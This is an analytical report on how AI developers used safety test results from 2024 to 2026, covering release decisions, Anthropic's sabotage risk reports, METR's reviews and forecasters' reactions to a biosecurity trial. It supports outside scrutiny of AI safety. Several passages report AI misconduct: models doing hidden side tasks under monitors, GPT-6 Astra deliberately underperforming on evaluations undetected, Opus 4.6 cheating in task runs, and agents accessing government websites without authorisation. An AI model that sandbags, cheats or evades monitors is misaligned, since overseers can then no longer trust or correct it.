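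Anthropic judged that Opus 5.5 did not reach the threshold for novel weapons, known as CB-2, but gave it the broader filters anyway. A developer can thus treat a threshold as the point where precautions become compulsory and still add some before a model reaches it. A result just below the threshold is therefore less useful to the developer than one well below it, because the developer may still add safeguards.

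OpenAI also varies its safeguards by model. According to *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, all three GPT-5.6 models have a fast filter for dangerous conversations, and the two larger ones, Sol and Terra, have a second filter that can interrupt an answer midway. The smallest, Luna, has only the first. This resembles Anthropic's practice, but a company might also leave out a safeguard to save money, so Luna's lighter protection is weak evidence that OpenAI was acting on a negative result.

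### Taking a precaution away

It is easier to withhold a safeguard from a new model than to remove one from an existing model. After giving Claude Opus 4 ASL-3 safeguards as a precaution, Anthropic promised to keep testing and said it might remove or adjust them if it concluded that the model was below the threshold. Doing so would have been a direct use of a negative result to relax a precaution. No developer did this in any of the decisions counted below, and Anthropic mostly added to the protections for its later models.

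The best precedent is from 2019, before companies had safety frameworks. That February, OpenAI announced the language model GPT-2 but published only a small version because it feared that people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It released larger versions in May and August and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far.

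OpenAI relaxed a precaution when it released the full GPT-2 model after seeing no misuse of the smaller versions. This negative result came from watching how people used those versions, rather than from testing what the full model could do. Propagandists might have used GPT-2 without anyone noticing, and outside researchers working with OpenAI had found that extremist groups could adapt it to write propaganda. Other people had also built similar models by November, so withholding the original no longer achieved much. The absence of visible misuse probably contributed to the decision, but OpenAI could have justified the release without it.

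A more recent restriction ended without any published finding of low danger. In June 2026, after a request from the Trump administration, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to customers the US government had cleared (Roytburg and Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI agrees to stagger rollout of its most powerful model*). Less than two weeks later the company announced a general release for July 9. *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026) attributes the delay to the government's concerns about cybersecurity. The government may have seen reassuring results before it agreed, but it may equally have been satisfied by new safeguards or had no remaining reasons to object.

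### Precautions added without proof of danger

By 2026 developers were often adding precautions because they could not rule out a danger, as Anthropic had done with Opus 4. In April 2026 Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview because of its hacking ability, giving access only to selected organisations that defend critical software, through a programme called Project Glasswing. The model had fallen short of Anthropic's standard for notable biological help, but that negative result did not offset the concern about hacking.

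Two months later Anthropic released a stronger model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was for general use and had filters that block risky work in biology and cybersecurity, while a small number of trusted partners received Claude Mythos 5, which lacked some of those filters. In its *System Card* (2026) for both, Anthropic concluded that the underlying model did not cross the CB-2 threshold, but called this judgement "much less clear" than for earlier models. Anthropic thought the model could probably speed up a well-funded team of experts trying to develop a new biological weapon, and might already replace a world-class specialist in a few areas. It therefore restricted biology research on Fable 5 despite the formally negative result.

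OpenAI faced a similar decision in August, when it tested an upcoming model called Astra. The company announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. It paused internal work with the model that did not meet stricter security rules. It also slowed the release, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026).

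Further tests confirmed the danger. On September 3, less than four weeks after the first warning, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, which its *Safety overview* (2026) describes as the company's first model to reach Critical in cybersecurity. OpenAI had strengthened its defences against misuse and planned to limit the most advanced cyber features to a group of testers at first. The finding of danger changed the terms and probably the date of the release, but did not prevent it.

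Later that month OpenAI did hold back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had become more persistent in completing tasks, and the company was worried about unauthorised behaviour. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont, 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*). The week before, OpenAI had paused training of its most advanced models after disclosing that AI agents had exceeded their instructions and accessed government websites without authorisation.

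The academics quoted in the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out* mostly welcomed the decision. Fazl Barez of Oxford University said that outsiders needed a way to learn how companies made such decisions, and called for independent oversight. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that the published information did not indicate how likely the model was to cause harm. The same complaint applies to most negative results. If a company doesn't publish its safety threshold, the public has to trust its judgment whether or not the model meets it.

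### Counting the decisions

The table covers 23 decisions by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. It includes a major model if its developer published a judgement about it under a safety framework, or restricted or delayed it on safety grounds. Two models released together have separate rows only if their safeguards or thresholds differed and the developer judged them separately. The table omits GPT-4 because OpenAI released it in March 2023, six months before the first safety framework, although outside testers had already found it ineffective at copying itself and acquiring resources.

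"Treated as crossed" means the developer applied the precautions for a threshold, whether or not it was sure the model had reached that threshold. "Known weapons" and "novel weapons" refer to Anthropic's two current thresholds for chemical and biological weapons.

| Date | Developer | Model | Main tests | Judgement | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | Biology, hacking, autonomy | Not crossed | Released with ASL-2 |
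| May 2024 | OpenAI | GPT-4o | Biology, hacking, persuasion, autonomy | Not crossed | Released |
| September 2024 | OpenAI | o1-preview | Biology, hacking, persuasion, autonomy | Not crossed | Released |
| February 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Weapons, AI research | Not crossed | Released with ASL-2 |
| March 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Weapons, hacking, AI research | Not crossed, but early warning for hacking | Released |
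| April 2025 | OpenAI | o3 | Biology, hacking, AI research | Not crossed | Released |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4 | Weapons, AI research | Not ruled out for weapons | Released with ASL-3 |
| May 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 4 | Weapons, AI research | Not crossed | Released with ASL-2 |
| July 2025 | OpenAI | ChatGPT Agent | Biology, hacking, AI research | Treated as crossed for biology | Released with stronger safeguards |
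| August 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 2.5 Deep Think | Weapons, hacking, AI research | Not ruled out for weapons | Released with extra protections |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | gpt-oss | Biology and hacking, after fine-tuning | Not crossed | Weights published |
| August 2025 | OpenAI | GPT-5 | Biology, hacking, AI research | Treated as crossed for biology | Released with stronger safeguards |
| October 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Biology, AI research | Not crossed | Released with ASL-2 |
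| November 2025 | Google DeepMind | Gemini 3 Pro | Weapons, hacking, AI research | Not crossed | Released |
| November 2025 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.5 | Weapons, AI research | Treated as crossed for weapons | Released with ASL-3 |
| April 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Mythos Preview | Hacking, biology | Sharp rise in hacking ability | Restricted to selected organisations |
| June 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Weapons, hacking, AI research | Known weapons treated as crossed, novel weapons not crossed | Fable 5 released with new filters, Mythos 5 restricted |
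| July 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | Hacking | High crossed, Critical not crossed | Released after a restricted preview |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | Hacking | Critical crossed | Released with stronger safeguards |
| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | Weapons, AI research | Known weapons treated as crossed, novel weapons not crossed | Released with broader biology filters |
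| September 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Weapons, AI research | Known weapons treated as crossed, novel weapons not crossed | Released without the broader filters |
| September 2026 | OpenAI | GPT-6.1 Astra | Behaviour | Below the company's bar | Held back |
| October 2026 | Anthropic | Claude Haiku 5.5 | Weapons, AI research | Known weapons treated as crossed, novel weapons not crossed | Released without the broader filters |

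In eight of the 23 cases, the developer released a model after judging that it had not crossed a threshold. In four more (Claude Sonnet 4, Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5), a weaker model got lighter safeguards than a stronger one from the same company. In ten cases the developer applied stricter safeguards or restricted access, and in one it withheld the model. No developer in these cases removed a safeguard because a later test had found little danger.

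These figures can't be read as a rate, because the list is incomplete and leaves out models such as Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5 that kept the safeguards of a closely related model. But the change over time is too large to be explained by which decisions the list includes. All six decisions up to April 2025 simply allowed a model to go ahead. Only two later decisions did so, those for gpt-oss and Gemini 3 Pro, and none of the eight from 2026 did.

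Developers still reported negative results in 2026, but for higher thresholds. After testing Sonnet 5.5, Anthropic could no longer omit the basic filters against weapons requests, but it could omit the broader ones. OpenAI accepted that Sol was High in hacking and found that it was below Critical. Such results still let developers avoid adding stronger safeguards to ones that are already strong.

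### Whether a negative result was ever decisive

A company that releases a model after a reassuring test result might have released it anyway, and developers rarely say what they would have done if the result had been different.

Anthropic's 2025 policy is an exception because it put the default in writing. Without a negative result, Haiku 4.5 would have needed ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic could have broken or changed the rule, and it had reason to expect a small model to pass. Haiku 4.5 is still the best example of a negative result deciding which safeguards a model received.

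The argument is slightly less direct for gpt-oss. OpenAI could not have enforced the safeguards its framework requires for a High model once people had downloaded the weights, so a finding of High capability should have stopped the release. OpenAI postponed the release in July, which suggests that it was willing to wait for the evaluation results. But its researchers claimed only that the results had contributed to the decision, and the company uses overall judgement to make such decisions, so a borderline result might not have stopped the release.

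The evidence that low-danger findings have permitted release is much weaker for models that stay on a developer's own servers. Astra's release shows that OpenAI will sell such a model even after a finding of Critical capability, provided that it considers the safeguards good enough. Release therefore does not depend on a negative result. A negative result for Astra would have saved OpenAI some weeks of delay, a good deal of engineering and the cost of monitoring every session in which the model used tools, which is a real benefit but a smaller one than permission to release.

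Many models are released without any published safety test results. China Economic Review (2026), in *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models*, reports on a review by the research firm SemiAnalysis of 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. Only 31 releases had a published safety result that matched a specific model, and only nine of those results were available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure for 813 releases.

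The companies may have run tests in private, and the 857 models must include many too weak to be worth testing seriously. But if a company releases models by default without publishing evidence of their safety, outsiders cannot attribute a release to a negative result or learn from that result. Several of these companies publish their models' weights, so a good negative result would be especially valuable to them, for the same reason it was to OpenAI with gpt-oss.

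A low-danger finding that permits a model's use can be wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI restored limited internal access to a model that could work on open-ended problems for long periods, after pausing it over safety and alignment failures. Tarre (2026), in *OpenAI restores limited access after safety failures*, reports that monitoring during internal use had revealed behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had missed. The persistence that made the model useful for mathematics also gave it more opportunities to misbehave, and short tests offer few of these. This false negative occurred in a setting where OpenAI could watch the model and switch it off.

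When OpenAI's testers pushed Astra to evade their monitors, they found that it could deliberately do badly in an evaluation without being caught. This is a further reason for caution, although Astra was acting under instruction and OpenAI's other tests suggested that it was better behaved than its predecessor.

### Decisions by governments

In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the US president on technology policy, recommended that the government not restrict open-weight models for the time being, because there was too little evidence to show either that restrictions were justified or that they never would be. It advised the government to collect evidence and prepare to act if the risks grew.

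That argument rests on a lack of evidence, so it is weaker than one based on tests for danger that found none. It still led to a decision because the default was to allow open-weight models, and supporters of restrictions had the burden of proof. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the same inconclusive evidence would have led the company to add safeguards.

Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, normally have to let independent outsiders evaluate a model for serious risks. They can skip this step for a "similarly safe or safer" model, which must score no higher on relevant quick tests than a reference model whose risks the developer has already found acceptable. The developer must also know of no other difference that would materially increase the risk.

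This is a sensible way to avoid repeating expensive work on minor variants. Haiku 4.5's scores relative to Sonnet 4's show how a developer might make the case and where that could be difficult. Haiku did worse than Sonnet 4 on most of the biology tests but clearly better on one long virology task, so a strict requirement to score no higher on any relevant test would have disqualified it.

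## Company risk reports and the outsiders who checked them

Most of the tests used in release decisions concern people misusing a model. In October 2025 Anthropic published its first full assessment of whether a model might contribute to a catastrophe by acting on its own. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) described this risk as "very low, but not fully negligible".

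Anthropic's report, which mainly covered Claude Opus 4, examined the risk of sabotage, in which a model uses its access inside an organisation in ways that make a later catastrophe more likely. For example, the model might distort safety research or leave weaknesses in code for a future model to exploit. Anthropic's policy required such a report only for models past its threshold for automating AI research, and the company had judged that Claude Opus 4 was below it. The report was therefore a practice run, and no decision depended on its conclusion.

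### Three connected claims

Anthropic (2025) based the rating on three claims. Opus 4 was unreliable at complex tasks that needed more than tens of minutes of independent work. It could not reliably hide its reasoning or the evidence of its actions on such tasks, even when told to. It was also unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

The evidence for the first claim came from ordinary capability tests and everyday mistakes, such as errors in simple arithmetic. For the second claim, Anthropic ran three tests of sabotage skills. One, SHADE-Arena, requires a model to complete both an innocent task and a harmful side task without a monitor noticing. When Opus 4 wrote out its reasoning before acting, it could not avoid mentioning the side task, which made it easy to catch. Anthropic admitted that better prompting might have improved the model's performance on these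 tests.

For the third claim, the company relied on monitoring of the model's use inside the company and on an alignment audit, in which testers put the model in simulated situations and look for bad behaviour. It also cited trials that serve as positive controls for the audit, in which researchers deliberately trained a model to have a hidden flaw and auditors found it.

The claims were meant to support each other. The third depends on the second, because a clean audit is reassuring only if the model could not have faked good behaviour. The second depends partly on the first, because a model that often makes mistakes would fail to hide bad behaviour often enough for somebody to notice. Anthropic added that Opus 4 resembled earlier models, which it knew well, and that monitoring and security limited what a badly behaved model could do.

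The three claims provide less reassurance than three independent pieces of evidence would, because a single mistake about Opus 4's capabilities could weaken all of them. If the model had been much more capable than it looked, it might also have been better at hiding its reasoning and fooling the audit. Anthropic recognised that losing any one of its argument's main supports could raise the risk substantially. It also said the claims gave less protection against harm from a single action than against long, elaborate plots. Its staff could not agree on a numerical probability, so it described the risk only as "very low".

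### METR's first review

The nonprofit METR began reviewing a draft of Anthropic's sabotage risk report in August 2025, more than two months before publication. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the full, unredacted text, a draft review by an internal Anthropic team, sample data from the audit, and the evidence Anthropic had used to rule out that the model had reached its threshold for AI research. METR also had Anthropic fill in a checklist of assumptions, such as that nobody had trained the model to conceal an ability. To test the answers, METR asked to interview employees who had not seen them. It had completed only one interview by the time it published its review. It noticed no substantial inconsistencies, but one interview would probably miss most misstatements.

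One of the assumptions concerned the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. If training penalises a model for what it writes there, the model may learn to leave out its bad intentions, which would make reading its reasoning a poor way to detect them. Anthropic first told METR that such penalties had been used only to a negligible extent. When METR asked for details, Anthropic looked again, found that the extent might not have been negligible and revised parts of the report.

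METR agreed that the risk of catastrophic sabotage from Opus 4 was very low. It had raised six significant issues with an earlier draft and still had three with the final one. Its main disagreement was that Anthropic's tests could miss bad intentions that a model might act on almost by instinct, without putting them into words, although METR considered these unlikely in a model as limited as Opus 4. METR also found the trials with planted flaws less convincing than Anthropic did, because the flaws were broad and easy to trigger, so they showed little about whether auditors would find subtle ones.

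Bowman and colleagues replied that they largely agreed with METR and the internal reviewers, though not with every concern. They said the exercise had led Anthropic to change how it trains models, partly to make a model's written reasoning reflect more faithfully what it is doing.

### A stronger model and a different argument

In February 2026, it was already hard to rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had crossed the threshold for automating AI research. Deciding whether a model had crossed it also required judgements that Anthropic called "more subjective than we would like". To avoid relying on those judgements alone, the company had already promised to write a sabotage report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model crossed the threshold.

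Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 again rated the risk "very low but not negligible", but relied less on the model's limited abilities. Opus 4.6 could do many tasks that would take a human specialist hours, though not always reliably. The claim about limited abilities therefore moved from the first of three to the last of four. The new first claim was that Anthropic's current training methods were unlikely to produce a model with persistent dangerous goals.

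Part of the evidence for this was that earlier models had been widely used without any sign of such goals. Anthropic warned that this reasoning works only for a model fairly similar to its predecessor. It also had Claude Opus 4.5 examine its training exercises and score each from 0 to 100 for how strongly it might encourage a model to seek power. The model failed to score a small minority of the exercises, and none of the others scored above 18. METR later learned that the unscored exercises were 4% of the total and that people at Anthropic had briefly checked them.

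METR again read the unredacted text for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) and asked Anthropic more than two dozen questions. It agreed with the rating. Its first major objection was that the alignment assessment might not be sensitive enough, because a model can often tell that a simulated scenario is artificial. METR also knew of misbehaviour that the assessment had missed. While measuring the length of tasks each model could complete, it had found 19 runs in which Opus 4.6 cheated and five in which Opus 4.5 did, although its procedures for the two models were not identical. METR was uncertain about the claim that Opus 4.6 could not hide bad goals from the assessment.

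The second objection was that Anthropic had provided very little evidence of an upper limit on what the model could do. The main evidence was a small staff survey, which METR did not trust to detect dangerous abilities as they emerged.

Anthropic also told METR privately that one of its sabotage tests had methodological problems and had probably overstated the model's ability. METR became slightly less worried about that result and slightly more worried that other experiments in the report had unnoticed faults. This response was right, because an error that exaggerates the danger is still evidence about how carefully the company checks its tests, including those with reassuring results.

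After Anthropic revised the report, METR withdrew two significant issues and six minor ones. METR said its confidence in the rating still depended partly on the public having already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident.

### Sixteen employees and a missing answer

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (February 2026) was the first under the company's new policy and covered all its models, including any used only internally. Anthropic rated the risks from sabotage and from known chemical and biological weapons "very low but not negligible". It rated novel weapons "low risk, but with substantial uncertainty". Its most confident rating, "very low" without qualification, was for the risk that AI would automate scientific research and speed it up more than society could cope with.

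The argument for that rating was that Opus 4.6 could not easily replace an entry-level researcher at Anthropic, so it could not fully automate AI research. AI research would probably be automated before other fields, so the model could not automate those either, and the risk was therefore very low.

The report's conclusion depended on the first step. Most of Anthropic's tests of this ability had become too easy to rule anything out, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 of its staff. The key question was whether Opus 4.6, with modest improvements to its tools and supporting software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Three people said this was likely, and two said it was already possible. Anthropic followed up with those five and concluded that they had been thinking of a different or easier threshold, or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It then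 reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) raised several objections to the survey:

- The lowest probability anyone could choose was "less than 50%". If all 16 people had privately put the chance at 40%, the survey would have looked just as reassuring.
- The survey's title and introduction told people that Anthropic would use it to decide whether the model had reached the threshold. The key table asked about abilities that "we don't expect to see", which may have encouraged low answers.
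- Anthropic followed up only with people whose answers implied more risk. This procedure could turn a yes into a no, but never a no into a yes. METR had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard, but it saw only summaries of the conversations.
- METR's own experiments on software developers had made it doubt that people can judge accurately how AI affects their work.

One of the five people also never directly said that the model fell short. Anthropic explained that this person had clearly been answering a different question, but that makes the answer missing, not negative. In its summary of the review, METR (2026) criticised the company for counting it as negative. Anthropic could have accurately reported that fifteen people put the chance below 50% after follow-up and one did not directly answer.

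The later steps of Anthropic's argument had gaps too. AI could greatly accelerate research without fully automating it, for instance if models did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic also gave no explicit argument that AI research would be automated before dangerous work in other fields was, although METR thought it probably would be.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It scored each of Anthropic's main claims separately for the quality of the reasoning and for whether it believed the claim. For this claim, it found significant problems with the reasoning but agreed with the conclusion. It would probably have disagreed if it had relied only on the evidence in the report. It was persuaded by its own tests of Opus 4.6 and by months of public use in which nobody credibly reported that the model had automated a field of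 research. Some unpublished information from Anthropic also helped, but METR would not have found it sufficient.

METR agreed with the report's conclusion but reached it by other means, so its agreement gives little reason to trust the survey. Anthropic's survey might have produced the same result for a much stronger model. The evidence from public use is also limited because it became available only after the release, too late to inform the decision to release the model.

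METR expected Anthropic to correct its description of the survey, and wrote a second version of the review without that complaint. The other significant issues remained. METR started the review in March and published it in May. By then Anthropic had a much stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, that the February section did not cover. The terms of the pilot allowed Anthropic to veto the review. Anthropic did not veto it or remove anything from it, but METR wants to limit future companies to redacting sensitive information. A veto is a serious weakness in a system of outside checks, because the public might never see the reviews that most contradict the company's report.

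### The ratings rise

Anthropic's risk rating first rose with Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company described the model as apparently its best-aligned release so far, but also as far more capable than earlier models and more often left to work by itself. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* quotes the company's rating for misalignment risk as "very low, but higher than for previous models". A better-behaved model can still pose a greater risk if people give it more to do and it can do more damage when it misbehaves.

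In August, Anthropic published its second company-wide report, covering events up to July 15. The table compares its ratings with those from February.

| Danger | Rating in February | Rating in August | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misalignment, including sabotage | Very low but not negligible | Low | Greater uncertainty after incidents during cybersecurity tests |
| Automated research | Very low | Low | Stronger models, and tests that no longer measured their progress |
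| Known chemical and biological weapons | Very low but not negligible | February's rating corrected to low | A gap in safeguards that was already open in February |

According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment risk because recent incidents had made it less certain, though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The company had mainly learned that it had been too confident, and it did not base the increase on a finding that the newest models had worse intentions.

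A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar (2026), a member of the US Congress, relays Anthropic's account that the earliest of the incidents in its evaluations happened in April and went undetected for about three months. The company began to review its records two days after OpenAI disclosed a similar failure. The incidents happened during tests, while Anthropic's monitoring mainly covers everyday internal work, so they are only indirect evidence about that monitoring. But both sabotage reports had treated the lack of warning signs as reassuring, and it is reassuring only to the extent that the company can notice such signs. For this reason, METR had recommended in 2025 that Anthropic put more effort into finding and recording incidents.

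The AI commentator thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, appreciates the candour of the August argument but does not accept that it supports "very low". Anthropic divided the risk into misalignment it knew about, unknown misalignment that would appear almost everywhere, and unknown misalignment that would appear only in particular circumstances. It argued that the first was unlikely to do much harm and the second was unlikely to exist. For the third, it relied heavily on past experience. It set aside the possibility that somebody had deliberately corrupted a model, because it considered this risk "low". As thezvi points out, the total risk cannot be lower than the risk of deliberate corruption alone. "Very low" therefore makes sense only if Anthropic left deliberate corruption out.

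The same critic had expected stronger arguments, since the company had every reason to present its best ones, and became slightly less confident that the risk was low after reading what it wrote. This was reasonable, because a case for safety that is weaker than the reader expected can be evidence against its own conclusion.

The report also included results on how well the monitoring works. Its second stage cuts the number of false alarms about 185-fold before people review what remains, but in two of the tests it also filtered out most of the real problems. A high miss rate may be tolerable if the misses are random and a model misbehaves often, because the monitors will eventually catch it. It is much less tolerable if a model can learn which kinds of misbehaviour get through.

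### Correcting an earlier judgement

The correction to the biology rating came from a gap in Anthropic's safeguards, not from stronger models. Anthropic introduced its biological filters with Claude Opus 4, but for eleven months, until April 2026, they did not cover the platforms where outside contractors rate and test its models. About 50,000 people had access through these platforms, and many of their employers did not screen staff well enough to exclude someone dangerous. Anthropic now says that its February report had not considered these platforms as a source of risk.

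A search of the old conversations found no clearly concerning misuse. An AI model flagged 1,197 conversations as high-risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 came from exercises in which contractors were supposed to attack the model. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random sample of 30 from the exercises.

The exercises produced about 378 flagged conversations. Finding nothing concerning in a sample of 30 means, at 95% confidence, that as many as roughly 35 of the total could be concerning. Anthropic acknowledged that a malicious person could probably have got a job doing such exercises, where misuse would have been easy to mistake for work. Staff also could not use this method to find anything the AI model had failed to flag. The search still makes widespread misuse unlikely, and Anthropic argued that most of the conversations were too short to have helped anybody much.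 But the company also concluded that it probably had other such problems it did not know about.

METR had not reviewed the biology sections of the February report. Even if it had, it might have missed the gap, because a reviewer working from a company's description of its safeguards can spot a weak argument more easily than an omission in the description.

Some judgements also depend on where the company sets its threshold. In May 2026, Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons, saying the change would match the danger more closely. The threshold had applied to models that could "significantly help" people make such weapons. According to The Next Web, it now applies to models that can stand in for scarce human experts, and Anthropic accepts that its models may give significant uplift without meeting this definition. The new definition may well be better, but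 it was already in force when Anthropic judged that Claude Fable 5, Mythos 5 and the autumn's models had not crossed the threshold. Those judgements therefore rule out less than they would have under the old definition.

### Automated research and Model 2

Anthropic's judgement about automated research had become less certain and less favourable. A Benzinga story carried by Webull reports that Anthropic rated this risk "low" and believed AI was speeding up the company's research significantly, though not yet doubling its pace. Anthropic's policy sets the threshold at a doubling of the pace of AI progress. This judgement at least covers acceleration short of full automation, which METR had found missing from the February argument.

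The August report also described an unreleased model known only as Model 2. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reports that employees used it heavily and found it noticeably better than Mythos 5 at many internal tasks. Anthropic told Axios that Model 2 was one of the exploratory models it routinely trains without intending to release them. Nothing in that explanation suggests that the company held it back because a test had found it dangerous.

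Model 2's lead over Mythos 5 varies between tests. On Anthropic's general capability index, Model 2 scored about 1.5 points higher, with wide error bars. On CoBench, a newer test of whether a model can find the causes of real problems that Anthropic's researchers had already solved, Model 2 scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Mythos 5 and 54.8% for Mythos Preview. Anthropic thinks a model that could fully replace its research staff would score about 85%. Model 2 is about 22 points below that, so the CoBench result is still negative, and scores can still rise as models improve. But Anthropic can't check the 85% figure until a model can do the job.

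Model 2 had not been through the full set of tests that Anthropic runs before a public release. Anthropic gave it a shorter review and first tried it in a limited number of better-protected settings. This is a sensible precaution, but it leaves outsiders with less evidence than they had for Opus 4.6. METR agreed with both of the February ratings it reviewed partly because the public had used Opus 4.6 without serious trouble, and there can be no such evidence for a model used only inside the company.

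### Who checked the August report

Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, has had the power to request an outside review of these reports. It did not request one for August. A METR employee did try to defeat Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, none as severe as those the company already knew about.

Anthropic also gave a copy of Mythos 5 access to internal messages, documents and code, and asked it to review the misalignment section. In 24 minutes, the model wrote a review calling the section candid and largely faithful to what the company knew. It also said part of the section was more reassuring than the full record supported, and criticised Anthropic for entirely removing an account of an informative incident. Anthropic published the criticisms and called them fair, but said it had not had time to fully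 address some of them.

Mythos 5 can search a company's internal records in minutes, so it could catch omissions that METR, working from selected documents, would miss. But it is a poor judge of whether it has hidden bad intentions, which is what the section was meant to rule out. If it did have them, its review would be worth very little. The review opens with a declaration of this conflict of interest.

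Outsiders have continued to check narrower questions. In February and March, METR studied the risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, in a pilot published as *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, MCNAIR reviewed Anthropic's biology assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1. Neither was a review of the August report, so its ratings for misalignment and automated research have not had the scrutiny that METR gave those in the February report.

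## Whether researchers and audiences give negative results their due

Whether a result is alarming or reassuring can determine how closely people examine it. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its staff about Claude Opus 4.6, it followed up only with the five whose answers implied more risk. A sceptical outsider can make the opposite mistake by searching a reassuring study for flaws and accepting an alarming one without scrutiny.

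Symmetric treatment means giving a study the same scrutiny and the same chance of publication whether or not it finds danger, and then changing one's estimate of the risk as far as the evidence warrants. The changes need not be equal in size, because an expected result should change the estimate less than a surprising one. Decisions need not be symmetric either. A government may want stronger evidence to drop a precaution against a pandemic than to adopt one, because dropping a precaution that is needed could do far more harm than adopting one that isn't. That is a good reason for caution in acting on an estimate, but not for raising the estimate above what the evidence supports.

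In *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) argues that researchers should scrutinise every safety claim as though it were false, and that a model's appearing to pass a test may itself be evidence of deception. The second point is true only in a narrow sense. Suppose that out of 1,000 models, 900 are harmless, 80 misbehave openly and 20 hide bad intentions. If 95% of the harmless models pass a test, along with 10% of the openly bad ones and all of the deceptive ones, then 883 models pass. A pass therefore slightly raises the chance that a model is deceptive, from 2% to 2.3%, but lowers the chance that it is dangerous in either way from 10% to 3.2%, so it is a reason to be less worried overall.

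### How forecasters responded to the Active Site trial

Active Site's trial is a rare case in which informed people's forecasts can be compared with a negative result. Before the results were in, Parry and colleagues at the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 77 people: 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions), 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices to complete the core tasks with only the internet, and 27% with both the internet and models. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

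So the trial contained two pieces of good news. Models helped novices less than forecasters expected, and novices did worse than expected without them. The virologists greatly overestimated how easily a beginner could do the work. Their median forecasts were a 30% success rate without models and 40% with them, an increase of only about a third. The superforecasters' medians of 8% and 16% were much closer to the actual results but implied that models would double the success rate. Both groups of forecasters were small, so the differences between their forecasts may be due to chance.

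The forecasters had also estimated the probability that people would cause a disease outbreak in 2028 that killed at least 100,000 people or did $1 trillion of damage. Three months later, 65 of them answered again after seeing the trial's results and one another's forecasts. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 kept it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

Thirty-nine of 65 people did not lower their estimates after a result this much better than most had predicted, and they may have had good reasons. The question covered laboratory accidents as well as attacks, experts as well as novices, and the models of 2028 instead of 2025. If novices with AI made up a tenth of someone's 0.3% estimate, ruling them out completely would lower it only to 0.27%, which many people would round back up to 0.3%. Forecasts of whether novices could carry out a full procedure for building a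 virus, which is much closer to what the trial measured, fell considerably further. Even the nine who raised their estimates may have had good reasons, since they had seen other people's forecasts and three more months of progress in AI.

The 15 people who had predicted the trial most accurately had the least to learn from it, yet six of them lowered their outbreak estimates. Of the other 50, 20 did so, which is the same share, 40%. If people were adjusting their estimates in proportion to their surprise, the share should probably be higher among the 50. These counts ignore how far each person moved, so they are only weak evidence that people weren't adjusting this way.

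Parry and colleagues also asked about a hypothetical repeat of the trial in 2026, with newer models and the same number of participants. The median outbreak estimate was 0.3% if only 5% of people succeeded with models, 0.7% if 25% did and 5% succeeded without them (a fivefold uplift), and 1.3% if half succeeded with models. The real trial's reassuring result had cut the median by a third, whereas a hypothetical worrying result more than doubled it.

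Much of that difference is reasonable. In a trial of the same size, a fivefold uplift would mean about 19 finishers with models and four without, a gap that chance would produce roughly two times in a thousand. The real trial had nine finishers in all and could not exclude a substantial benefit. A jump from no visible uplift to fivefold in a year would also suggest that the risk would keep growing. But 19 finishers would be a success rate of 25%, slightly lower than the 27% that the median forecaster had expected from 2025 models when the median outbreak estimate was 0.3%. The prospect of that many novices succeeding had apparently not alarmed the forecasters much, partly because they had also expected more people to succeed without AI.

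Median forecasts can't show whether anyone was biased. The median forecaster may be a different person before and after the trial, not everyone answered twice, and people may react differently to a real alarming result than to a hypothetical one. A better test would check each forecaster separately, using the conditional forecasts that Active Site wanted recorded in advance. A forecaster's estimate after the trial should match the one they gave earlier for the outcome that occurred, unless something else had changed.

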